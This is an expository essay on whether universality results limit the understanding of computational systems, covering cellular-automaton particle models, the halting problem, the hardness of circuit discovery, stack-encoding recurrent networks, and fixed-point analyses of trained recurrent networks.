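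Most rings have many blocks, so the rule settles competition between small blocks before competition between larger ones. Suppose 30 zeros and then 50 ones lie between a region of 1s on the left and a region of 0s on the right. γ and μ each hit a β, and the resulting η and δ meet and form a new β. The particles' speeds imply that the new β forms 40 cells, twice the difference between 50 and 30, to the right of the original border between the zeros and the ones. The region of 1s on the left now covers 70 of those 80 cells. This larger region then competes with regions further away.

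The particles also explain the mistakes. In one run, 48% of the cells started as 1s, but after the first eight steps, when the domains had formed, the ring had 65 cells in blocks of 1s and 44 in blocks of 0s. The race then correctly picked 1s as the majority in the blocks, although most cells had started as 0s. In other runs the domains form with the correct majority, but its blocks are scattered among those of the minority, which cut them off one at a time. This happens more often on longer rings, so Rule A is less accurate on them. Rule B uses the same strategy with stripes in place of the checkerboard, but one of its two racing boundaries approaches β at half the speed of the other. This biases the race, and in one run Rule B chose 0s on a ring with 85 ones and 64 zeros.

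Crutchfield and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing table entries in Rule A's ancestors so that the checkerboard could not spread. In two early ancestors this made no significant difference. In a later one, from generation 17, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 54%. The checkerboard had apparently arisen as a useless by-product and become useful later. This is better evidence than breaking one transistor at a time in the 6502, because the particle account explains why the checkerboard should matter in one rule and not in another.

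Together with Wim Hordijk, they then built a model that contains no cells. It starts with randomly placed particles, in the proportions found once the domains have formed, and moves them at the listed speeds until they have disappeared or time runs out. For Rule A the model predicted an accuracy of 77.5%, exactly the measured figure. For five ancestors it was off by between 0 and 5.6 percentage points, with the largest error for an ancestor with a long-lived pattern that the list of domains left out. The starting proportions came from the automaton's own runs, so the model predicts the outcome of the races but not how the ring first settles into blocks. Even so, this is the kind of dynamical theory that was missing for the recordings of the 6502. It uses a handful of boundary types and a rule for what follows each collision to explain how the automaton works, when it fails and how often.

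The three domains are visible to the naked eye, but a system can look patternless and still have a simple description at the right level. Computational mechanics, the framework used in this analysis and since applied to transformers, finds such a description for another automaton, Rule 18. Pictures of Rule 18 look random, but in most of the row every other cell is 0 and only the cells in between vary. Removing that pattern leaves boundaries that wander at random and disappear in pairs when they meet.

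### What universality rules out

Universality does put strong limits on what anyone can know in advance. The best known is the halting problem, which is that no program can determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. To see why, suppose such a program H existed. Then somebody could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to predict whether p would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that p stops, and stops otherwise. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and can't exist.

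Cook's construction extends this to Rule 110. When Rule 110 runs from a starting row that he constructs, the 14-cell string 01101001101000 appears at some point if and only if the simulated Turing machine halts. A method that could always determine whether this string will ever appear would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. For example, no general test can tell whether a program returns 0 for every input. Given any machine and its input, one can write a program that first runs the machine on that input and then returns 0. This program returns 0 for every input exactly if the machine halts, so a general test for the property would solve the halting problem. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* mentions a related practical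 result, that nobody can write a perfect antivirus program.

Rice's theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs, so it doesn't show that nobody can fully understand a neural network capable of universal computation. Some programs, such as the adding machine, are easy to explain. Even for Rule 110, which is universal, it is easy to check that an endless row of 0s stays unchanged forever.

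Rule 110 is a single system, though, and the result about the 14 cells applies to it directly. No procedure can predict what it will do from every starting row, and a universal language model with unlimited memory would have a similar limit for its prompts. But the limit is on prediction across all inputs, so we can still know how gliders move and collide and work out many particular runs, including Cook's.

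The limit also depends on unbounded memory or time. A ring of 149 cells has only 2¹⁴⁹ possible states, so every run eventually repeats, whatever the rule. One pass through a transformer performs a fixed number of operations for an input of a given length and then stops. If the input has limited length, a computer could in principle run the network on every possible input, record every internal value, and answer any question about those values. In practice there are too many inputs to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of only 20 tokens.

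### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram argues more broadly that many systems with simple rules have what he calls computational irreducibility, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do with much less work than running them step by step. Universality gives this some support, because a fast way of predicting every run of Rule 110 would also be a fast way of predicting every computer program, including programs that have no shortcut.

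In a 2024 essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram applied the idea to neural networks. He made small random changes to toy systems, similar to cellular automata but with rules that can differ from cell to cell, and kept the changes that did not make the results worse. The systems learned simple tasks, but the patterns inside them showed no obvious design. In his view, machine learning finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together and perform the task, much as a builder might make a wall from oddly shaped stones. He therefore does not expect there to be a general account of how trained networks work that people can understand.

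This might turn out to be right about many networks, but universality doesn't establish it. Rule A also came from a search, and nobody planned its 128 entries, yet we can predict how often it succeeds from a short list of particles. Wolfram holds that irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and Rule A seems to be one. Whether most of what a language model does lies inside such pockets is an empirical question. The lack of evident design in Wolfram's toy systems is weak evidence that it doesn't, since Rule 18 also looked random until somebody found the right pattern to remove. Even where no shortcut exists, we may still be able to explain a process, because someone can know why each step of a calculation follows from the last without being able to skip to the end.

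### How hard it is to find circuits

A more serious worry for trained networks is that a question can have an answer that takes far too long to find. Much current research is a search for circuits, small parts of a network responsible for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this search is in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of plain layers of units and also form part of every transformer.

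One problem Adolfi and colleagues studied is to find, for a given network, input and number u, a circuit of at most u units that produces the same output on its own as the whole network does. Trying every set of units is impractical, because even 100 units have about 10³⁰ subsets. They proved that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but no known method finds one in reasonable time in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. If the circuit must match the network on *all* inputs, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may then be intractable. The difficulty remains if the network is shallow. It also remains if the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest, under any of the five notions of approximation they considered.

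The gap between one input and all inputs may help explain why a circuit often reproduces a network's behaviour on the test data but fails on other data. In an earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi and colleagues questioned the common belief that networks are easy to reverse-engineer because researchers can observe and disturb every part. Their proofs add a mathematical reason for doubt to the practical one from the 6502.

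Some less ambitious questions are tractable. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for a circuit that works on a given input, together with one unit whose removal breaks it. The circuit may contain any number of superfluous units. A simple way to find one is to remove units one at a time until the output changes. The last unit removed is the one that breaks the circuit, and the circuit is what remained just before its removal. They observe that a popular automated method also removes one component at a time, which would explain why it often finds something useful but not a smallest circuit. It is also quick to find the units that respond strongly to one given set of inputs and weakly to another.

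Practical methods give up guarantees for speed. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs a practical amount of computation, which grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. That is consistent with the hardness results as long as the method does not always find the best circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the circuit a search returns can depend heavily on the measure of performance and on the cut-off for counting a connection as important. It therefore gives each connection a number instead of either including or excluding it. Other research, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), aims to automate circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

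Like universality, these hardness results are about a class of networks. They show that, if the standard conjectures hold, every fast method fails on some networks in the class, but a particular trained network might be much easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often disagree with one another or return circuits that don't behave like the network. They recommend finding out what structure trained networks have, designing searches that use it, and asking questions that rely partly on concepts at a level between circuits and algorithms.

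## A recurrent network built by hand to run any program

Rule 110 gets its unlimited memory from an endless row of cells, but a recurrent network has only a hidden state of fixed length. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag nevertheless proved, in papers from 1992 and 1995, that a recurrent network can imitate any Turing machine. Their network stores the machine's tape in the digits of two numbers. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló stress in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) that the number of units and weights stays the same however much memory the computation needs.

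### A stack in one number

A stack is a list that a machine can change only at one end, called the top. The machine can read the top item, remove it, or add a new item above it. Siegelmann and Sontag store a stack of bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, with b₁ on top, as a single number between 0 and 1:

q = Σ (2bᵢ + 1)/4ⁱ

In this encoding, the stack is a base-4 fraction with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The stack 1, 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, and an empty stack is 0.

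Instead of the ReLU, each unit applies a function s that clips its weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1. So s(x) is 0 if x is negative, 1 if x is greater than 1, and x itself in between. Clipping and simple arithmetic are enough for every stack operation:

| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1, 0 (q = 13/16) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | s(4q − 2) | s(5/4) = 1 |
| Check that the stack is not empty | s(4q) | s(13/4) = 1 |
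| Remove the top bit | 4q − 2(top) − 1 | 1/4, the stack 0 |
| Add a 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 29/64, the stack 0, 1, 0 |
| Add a 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 61/64, the stack 1, 1, 0 |

Ordinary binary digits would not work. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025), in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, explain that the first binary digit is 0 for a number slightly below 1/2 and 1 for a number slightly above it. A network can't reproduce this jump because its output is a continuous function of its input. With the digits 1 and 3 in base 4, every stack with a 0 on top lies below 1/2 and every stack with a 1 on top is at least 3/4. The function s(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 between these two values, where no stack lies.

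### From two stacks to a computer

Two stacks can represent a tape if one holds the squares to the left of the head and the other holds the square under the head and everything to its right. In both stacks, the square nearest the head is on top. To write a symbol and move right, the machine removes the top of the right stack and adds the new symbol to the left stack. To write a symbol and move left, it replaces the top of the right stack with the new symbol and then moves the top symbol of the left stack onto the right stack.

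The machine from the first section that added 1 and 2 started on the leftmost 1 of 110111. In this code its first two steps are:

| | Left of the head | Left number | Under the head and to the right | Right number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (empty) | 0 | 110111 | 3967/4096 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 10111 | 895/1024 |
| After step 2 | 01 | 13/16 | 0111 | 127/256 |

The head can safely move past the end of the stored tape. An empty stack reads as 0, and removing a bit from it gives −1, which s turns back into 0, so the stack acts as an endless supply of blank squares. Machines with more symbols can use several bits per symbol.

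The network also needs a part that applies the machine's rules. It has one unit for each state, and the unit for the current state is 1 while the others are 0. For each pair of state and symbol, another unit computes a logical AND, which is 1 only if the machine is in that state and that symbol is under the head. Exactly one of these units switches on, and it selects the next state and the stack operations. The network can compute the result of every possible operation and set the unneeded results to 0. If v is one of these results, and d is 1 when the current rule uses it and 0 otherwise, then s(v + d − 1) equals v when d is 1 and 0 when d is 0. The sum of these values is therefore the result that the current rule uses.

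*On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2023) describes a simplified layout where two units hold the stacks, two more hold the top symbols and the rest of the main units represent the state. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) adds that the number of units grows only in proportion to the size of the Turing machine. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the network can simulate the stack machine step for step. Stacks are convenient but not essential, and *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) gives a construction without them.

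Since some Turing machines are universal, so are some of these networks. Siegelmann (2003) reports in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* that she and Sontag counted 886 units in one such network. It can compute every computable function, and the input determines which one. Knowing all the network's weights is therefore not enough to tell which function it will compute, just as knowing the rule table of Turing's universal machine is not enough.

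Bournez and colleagues have a similar result for approximation. They describe one fixed network, at most 12 units wide, that approximates any piecewise linear function with rational coefficients to any desired accuracy, if it runs for enough steps and receives a description of the function along with the input. Only the description changes from one function to another, whereas in the usual approximation theorem the weights change.

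### How many bits fit

Each bit on the stack takes two binary digits of q, so the 53 digits of a standard double-precision number can hold about 26 bits. The proof gets its unlimited tape by allowing numbers with as many digits as the computation needs. It also allows the network to run for any number of steps after reading its input. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that recurrent networks in practice usually make one update for each input symbol and that hardware soon limits how much a single unit can store.

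The 2026 software library from the first section, which turns Turing machines into networks, includes two versions of Siegelmann and Sontag's design that show how soon this happens. One version uses base 4 and takes four network updates for each step of the machine. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* reports that this version is stable for typical inputs. The compact version takes only one update per step, but it needs base 40 for two stacks, so each removal multiplies any rounding error by 40. In double precision the error starts at about 2⁻⁵³. It reaches about 0.03 after nine removals and exceeds 1 after ten, which is larger than the whole range of q. By this calculation the network should work through nine removals, and the paper reports that the network's performance degrades after about eight.

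The example program checks whether brackets are balanced, as in (()()). With exact arithmetic, the compact network would be right about strings of any length. In double precision, it is reliable for strings of eight brackets. The library's other design, a transformer, avoids this problem because it stores only 0s and 1s.

A recurrent network with limited precision has only finitely many possible hidden states. If it also makes a fixed number of updates per symbol, it is a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. A finite automaton can find the remainder when a number of any length is divided by 7, because it only has to keep track of the remainder so far, but it cannot check brackets nested to every depth. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that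 networks of simple on-off units recognise only regular languages when both precision and the number of updates per symbol are restricted in this way, and that recurrent networks become Turing complete when both restrictions are lifted. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* reports a proof by Korsky and colleagues that finite-precision networks of ReLU units are equivalent to finite automata.

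Being only a finite automaton has little practical effect. Ten units with 32 bits each have up to 2³²⁰ joint states, or about 10⁹⁶, and an automaton of that size could follow brackets nested far deeper than anyone will ever write. We can't learn what a trained network does with a string of 20 brackets by classifying it as Turing complete or as a finite automaton.

Siegelmann and Sontag's proof needs only rational weights. If the weights can be any real numbers, Siegelmann reports, the networks can compute some functions that no Turing machine can. The infinitely many digits of a weight can store a list of answers. For example, the nth digit might record whether the nth computer program halts, and the network would only need to remove digits until it reached the right one. Siegelmann defends such weights as a reasonable idealisation, arguing that planets follow exact physical constants whether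 or not anyone can measure them. But someone would first have to put the answers into the weight, and the proof includes no method for doing that.

### Errors and noise

An inaccurate weight can also cause errors, even when the arithmetic is exact. Suppose the network's builder sets the weight 4 in the removal rule to 4.01. A very long stack of 0s has q close to 1/3, and removing a 0 should leave q almost unchanged. With the faulty weight, four removals take q from 0.333 to 0.337, 0.350, 0.404 and then 0.619. Reading the top then gives about 0.47, which is neither 0 nor 1. Making the weight four times more accurate allows roughly one more removal.

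Siegelmann describes the same behaviour more favourably, as a weak form of robustness. She and Sontag proved that up to step t of a computation, the result depends only on a number of digits proportional to t, in both the weights and the units. A small enough error is therefore harmless in a run of known length, but no single margin of error is safe for runs of every length.

This matters for systems that nobody builds to exact specifications, such as brains. Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, argues that the universality proofs are irrelevant to biology because every system then known to simulate Turing machines with a fixed number of variables lacked structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact. He distinguishes a lack of structural stability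 from chaos. Chaotic systems can exist in nature, even though their individual runs are hard to predict.

Cristopher Moore, whom Akhlaghpour credits with the first proof that such systems can simulate Turing machines, conjectured in 1998 that no structurally stable system with a fixed number of variables is universal. Akhlaghpour reported in 2020 that the conjecture still stood, though it remains unproved. If Moore is right, no recurrent network that can tolerate small errors in its weights is exactly universal.

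Random noise can reduce the power of these networks further, but its effect depends on the kind of noise. Siegelmann reports that when every unit has access to a biased coin whose bias is a real number, networks with rational weights can compute more than Turing machines. Under richer, continuous kinds of noise, the same sort of network may recognise only regular languages, or even only definite ones. A language is definite if some fixed number of final symbols is always enough to determine whether a string belongs to it. For example, the language of strings that end in 1 is definite, but the language of strings with an even number of 1s is regular and not definite, because a single 1 at the start can change the answer however long the string is.

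Unlike a proof of universality, a limit this low would tell us something about a trained network if it applied, namely that the network forgets. To find out whether it applies, we would have to measure the network's noise and check how its internal states respond to that noise, and we would then already be studying the network's dynamics.

### Interpretable by construction

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* explains why trained networks are not as interpretable as the ones it constructs, even when they compute the same function. Training may put the units in any order, rescale them and mix their roles. A layer of H units has H! possible orderings, more than three million for H = 10. The paper describes this as a fundamental limit on interpreting a network after training.

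The number of ways to order the units is a weak reason for pessimism. Shuffling the labels on the 6502's transistors would not change how the chip works, and an engineer could still find the adder by following the wires. A more serious obstacle is that the contents of a stack might be spread over many units, none of which holds q. The main difficulty is that a trained network may not use a stack at all.

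Even the constructed network would be hard to explain for someone who had only recordings of it. The top bit largely determines a stack unit's value, and each bit further down makes a smaller difference. For example, the stack 1, 0 has the value 0.81, and the stack 1, 0, 1 has the value 0.86. An analyst who averaged over many runs might well conclude that the unit represents the top bit with some noise, and miss that the apparent noise encodes the rest of the stack. The formula for q explains these small differences, and together with the rule table it lets us predict each state from the one before. That is a complete dynamical theory of the network, but we have it because Siegelmann and Sontag designed the network around it.

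Training is unlikely to arrive at their design. In a conversation published as *Hessameddin Akhlaghpour outlines how RNA may implement universal computation* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Akhlaghpour explains that deep learning searches by making small moves through the space of possible weights. It can't find a solution that is a single point if nearby weights provide no information about it. Almost all networks in use tolerate small errors in their weights, and he says that, as far as anyone knows, such networks are never the ones that the universality proofs describe. Pérez and colleagues also note that Turing completeness doesn't ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice, and that researchers have therefore added external memory to recurrent networks.

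The library would allow a direct test of this, because its networks are ordinary software modules that an optimiser can train further. Its paper lists as open questions how much the weights can change before the simulation fails and whether further training would replace the general procedure with shortcuts.

### Akhlaghpour's case for universality

Akhlaghpour agrees that the proofs are irrelevant to the networks people study, but he still thinks universality is central to biology, and that the standard models of the brain are inadequate because they lack it.

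Akhlaghpour begins by arguing that a universal computing system must be able to add memory during a computation, and that its description must not fix the amount in advance. A laptop is finite, but its programs do not depend on how much memory it has, so it can handle longer inputs if its owner plugs in more. For this reason, he rejects the common argument that real machines are only finite automata because the world is finite. That argument, he says, would also make finite automata unrealistic, since they can read inputs of any length. An ordinary recurrent network, by contrast, has a size fixed by its description. It can expand its memory only by using more digits, which he estimates gives it a few dozen bits at best and which makes it structurally unstable.

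Akhlaghpour also argues from evolution. Universality is easy to achieve when memory can grow, and people have repeatedly found it by accident, as with Rule 110. A universal computer would greatly help an organism find food, navigate and develop from a single cell. Evolution has produced eyes with lenses and apertures, so he finds it hard to believe that it failed to produce a universal computer, which is much simpler. He therefore expects life to have one that biologists have not yet found.

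Akhlaghpour suggests looking for it in RNA, whose molecules are strings in a four-letter alphabet and can grow longer. To show that this is feasible, he describes a set of simple editing rules, in which enzymes cut and join RNA at fixed positions near certain sequences. Together the rules can carry out any computation, using a formalism from the 1920s called combinatory logic. The RNA's folding matches up the brackets in the formulas. The theory predicts that cells edit RNA so that it differs radically from the DNA it was copied from, and that these edits affect behaviour or development. Akhlaghpour concedes that there is very little evidence of such editing so far. He says the theory would be refuted if random sequences could replace most of the DNA that does not code for proteins without disrupting cells, development or cognition.

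Akhlaghpour also argues that, in machine learning, the range of functions a system can learn affects how it generalises. A learner uses examples to choose among the functions its system can express. If the system can express only lookup tables, it may reproduce every example of addition it has seen, but it will fail on new ones. If it can express programs, it might find the program for addition, which works for all numbers. Akhlaghpour does not claim that current networks are lookup tables, but he does argue that the networks people train cannot learn every computable function.

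Much of this is compatible with the argument that universality does not explain a trained network. Akhlaghpour told Middlebrooks that having a universal computer does not mean one can solve everything, because somebody still has to find the algorithm. If biologists discovered his RNA computer, they would know that cells could run any program but not which programs they run. His criticism of standard network models is also a claim about what a class of systems *cannot* do, and such a claim applies to every member of the class.

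The disagreement is about where to look for an explanation. Akhlaghpour thinks researchers should ask early whether a system is universal, because the answer determines what kind of memory they should look for. An expandable memory with separate places to write and read is a substantial fact about a mechanism. Asking about universality first might lead researchers to look for such a memory, which they might never think of if they only recorded neurons. The 6502 example supports him to some extent, since knowing what to look for would have helped there too.

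Akhlaghpour's argument works only if brains or cells are universal. Nobody has shown that they are, and he acknowledges that he is relying on intuition. Many systems, such as PowerPoint, are universal but never make use of universality, so the fact that it is easy to reach is poor evidence that organisms depend on it. Middlebrooks objected that organisms need to solve their own problems, which is different from being able to compute anything, and asked why people are not much better at mathematics if they have universal computers inside them. Akhlaghpour answered that some people are very good at it. The premise is even harder to defend for a trained recurrent network, whose hidden state has a fixed length and precision that anyone can check.

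## A trained recurrent network explained by its fixed points

Siegelmann and Sontag could account for every state of their network because they had planned it, but nobody plans the hidden states of a trained recurrent network. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) developed a method for working out how a trained network produces its outputs. They search for fixed points, which are hidden states that the update rule leaves unchanged, and then examine how the network behaves near each one.

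### Finding the fixed points

Suppose the input is constant, so that one update takes the hidden state h to F(h). The search uses a measure of speed, half the squared distance that the state moves in one update:

q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²

It is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point, where the state barely moves. (Sussillo and Barak wrote the formula for networks that change continuously, but the method works in the same way for step-by-step updates.)

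We can try this on a network with a single unit. Let F(h) = tanh(2h), where tanh is a common activation function that maps every number to one between −1 and 1.

| h | F(h) | q(h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.0047 |
| 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.0011 |
| 0.9575 | 0.9575 | 0 |

Negative values mirror the positive ones, so the three fixed points are −0.9575, 0 and 0.9575. The slope of F determines what happens near each point. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small deviation doubles with every update, from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.04, and the state moves away. At the other two points the slope is about 0.17, so a small deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size with each update. These two points are attractors, and the unstable point at 0 is the boundary between them.

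The unit can therefore store one bit, and we can predict how it will respond to a disturbance. If it rests at −0.9575 and an input pushes it up by 0.9, it lands just below 0 and returns to −0.9575. A push of 1 takes it just above 0, so it moves to the other attractor. It takes seven updates to get within 0.01 of that attractor, because movement near the unstable point is slow. After a push of 1.9, it takes only one update.

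In a network with many units, a matrix J takes the place of the slope. For a small deviation d from a fixed point h*,

F(h* + d) ≈ h* + Jd

Along each eigenvector of J, an update only rescales the deviation, by a factor equal to the eigenvalue. The deviation fades if the eigenvalue's magnitude is less than 1, grows if it is greater than 1, and persists if the eigenvalue is very close to 1. Complex eigenvalues describe rotation. A saddle is a fixed point where deviations shrink in some directions and grow in others.

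Running the network can find attractors, because the state settles there, but not saddles, because the state moves away from them. Sussillo and Barak therefore keep the weights fixed and use an optimiser to adjust the hidden state to minimise q. They repeat this from many states that the network passed through during its task.

### A network that remembers three bits

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is normally 0, with occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of pulses on the other two, so the network has to store which of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs is current.

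The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination. Sixteen are saddles with a single unstable direction. A state that starts just beside one of these saddles settles into one memory or another, depending on which side it starts on. The remaining two fixed points have four unstable directions and no obvious use.

To test whether the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak chose the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and increased the size of the pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle until it crossed to the new memory. The saddle plays the same role as the point at 0 in the one-unit network.

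This arrangement can't be deduced from the task alone. Three separate copies of the one-unit network would also store three bits, but with 3³ = 27 fixed points: 8 attractors, 12 saddles with one unstable direction, 6 saddles with two, and 1 point that is unstable in all three directions. The trained network has a different mixture, with more than one saddle between some pairs of memories. Sussillo and Barak note that networks designed to store eight patterns do not have these redundant saddles.

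The method can also explain movement that stays far from any fixed point. A network of 200 units learned to produce sine waves at 51 different frequencies, with a constant input selecting the frequency. For each frequency, the network's state followed a loop around a fixed point, and the rotation speed calculated from the eigenvalues at that point closely matched the frequency of the wave.

### Memories that drift

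Some tasks require a network to remember a quantity instead of choosing among a few options. Sussillo and Barak trained another network, with 100 units, to output the average of the last two pulses it received, which could be any size. The trained network had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points and only two exact fixed points, whereas a designer might have used a plane of fixed points, with one direction for each remembered value. A state on the sheet hardly moved during a trial of about 30 seconds but drifted over 1,000 seconds, so the network should give wrong averages if the gap between pulses is long enough.

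When Sussillo and Barak added a little random noise to the weights, the output drifted more and the slow points became less slow. But the sheet stayed in roughly the same place, and the mean squared error remained below 0.01. The trained network can tolerate small errors in its weights because its memory only has to last as long as the task, whereas in the hand-built network a tiny error in one weight soon makes a long stack unreadable.

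A network with eight attractors and a network with none are both consistent with the universality proofs and with a related theorem that recurrent networks can approximate any dynamical system. We can use the fixed points to estimate how large a pulse must be to change a memory and how long the memory will last.

### Keeping score in a review

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to the practical task of classifying reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews, and single sentences from film reviews. Their main example is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), in which extra units called gates control what the hidden state keeps.

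The activity of single units looked hard to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. The search found about 500 points where the state barely moves without input, and they lie close to a line. The network's output depends on the position of the state along this line. Words like "amazing" push the state towards the positive end and words like "horrible" towards the negative end. Neutral words hardly move it, so the network in effect keeps a running score of good and bad words.

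The eigenvalues determine how long a word's effect lasts. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, a fraction λⁿ of a deviation remains after n words. In the slowest direction, deviations lasted about 1,000 words (λ = 0.999). An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so 84% of the first word's effect in that direction survives to the end. In the next two directions, deviations lasted about 100 words (λ = 0.99), so only 17% survives.

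The linear approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the hidden state after a single word with an error of around 10%. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. The fixed-point description is therefore less complete than the particle model of the counting automaton, which reproduced the automaton's accuracy. But a linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the linearised network did worse because of approximation errors rather than the limited power of linear models.

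Keeping score is also nearly enough for the task. A simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and 88.5% on IMDB, higher than all four kinds of network. But a network that only kept score would misread phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that their networks had another mechanism for these phrases, but had not found one.

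*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) addresses this problem with a network trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens only the next word, while "not" affects the next four. This network also had a line of slow points, as well as directions in which deviations faded quickly. One of these directions was associated with the single-step effect of "extremely" and others with the longer effect of "not". The explanation therefore still includes the running score, but adds a short-lived memory for the modifier.

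The same approach extends to more than two classes. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors of a network that sorts text into N classes form a shape with N − 1 dimensions. For three classes, the shape is a triangle, and the state's position within it records the evidence for each class.

### Thousands of networks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested whether the analysis works beyond a few convenient networks. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using every combination of four designs, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with 30 random starts for each combination. "Universality" in the title means that different networks arrive at the same solution, and is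 unrelated to Turing machines.

They first measured how well a linear transformation could turn one network's activity into another's. The geometry of the activity, measured this way, differed systematically with the networks' design and activation function. In one test, trained networks could resemble untrained ones more than they resembled trained networks with a different activation function, so similarity by this measure is poor evidence that two networks work the same way.

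They also drew a graph for each network, with a node for every fixed point and arrows showing how often a state that started just beside one fixed point ended up at another. On the three-bit memory task, these graphs were very similar for all the designs. In the networks that produced sine waves, the arrangement of fixed points did not vary systematically with design or activation function.

The method of comparison probably makes the agreement look somewhat stronger than it is. It can only compare networks that have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number on the memory task. They discarded fewer than 10%, but those networks are the most likely to have learned a different solution. On the third task, which requires adding up one noisy signal and ignoring another, the pattern of fixed points still varied with the activation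 function. The simplest design stored the sum in one direction, while designs with gates spread it over many. In the sentiment study, one network of the simplest design was also an exception, because its state oscillated when processing Yelp reviews.

### Parts that serve several tasks

Each of these networks had learned only one task. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on 15 tasks in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, using an extra input to select the task. In one task, the network receives a direction, remembers it for a while and then responds in that direction. In another, it must respond in the opposite direction. The network used the same ring of fixed points for both, with each position on the ring standing for a direction. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable piece of dynamics a dynamical motif.

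To check whether two tasks share a motif, they gradually changed the task input from one to the other, in about 20 steps, and followed the relevant fixed points. If the points moved smoothly and their stability did not change, the network was using the same motif for both tasks. Larger networks without noise also shared motifs between tasks, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

Driscoll and colleagues could also explain the effects of damage, which the damage experiment on the 6502 had not done. When they switched off a group of units most active during delayed responses, performance dropped only on tasks with delayed responses. The ring normally rotates when it is time to respond, so that the remembered direction can affect the output, but without these units it hardly rotated. The damage barely moved the fixed points that the network used earlier in the trial.

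The motifs matched groups of units only in networks whose units could not have negative outputs. Networks with tanh units had similar motifs, but these did not line up with particular units, so a search for specialised groups of units would have missed them.

Knowing the motifs also helps predict what a network will learn easily. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks, one that required reversing a direction and one that required remembering it. They then taught the networks to remember a direction and reverse it, training only the weights for the new task's input. These networks learned the new task about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to reverse a direction learned it much more slowly or not at all.

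### Van Gelder's alternative to computation

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that dynamics could replace computation as an explanation of minds. His main example was the governor that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed, an invention usually credited to James Watt. A computational governor would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction, adjust the steam valve and start again. Watt's governor has two weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open it. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine affect each other continuously, and a few equations explain the result without referring to symbols or separate steps. Van Gelder and Robert Port claim that "dynamical and computational systems are fundamentally different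 kinds of systems", in a passage quoted in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

However, a single system can fit both descriptions. The three-bit network is a dynamical system and also a finite automaton whose states are the eight attractors. Under the automaton's rules, for example, a pulse of +1 on the second input sets the second bit to +1 and leaves the others unchanged. These rules explain why the network's outputs are right, but they don't cover a pulse of half the usual size, so we need the dynamics to predict its effect. But a list of attractors and saddles doesn't show that they represent three independent bits.

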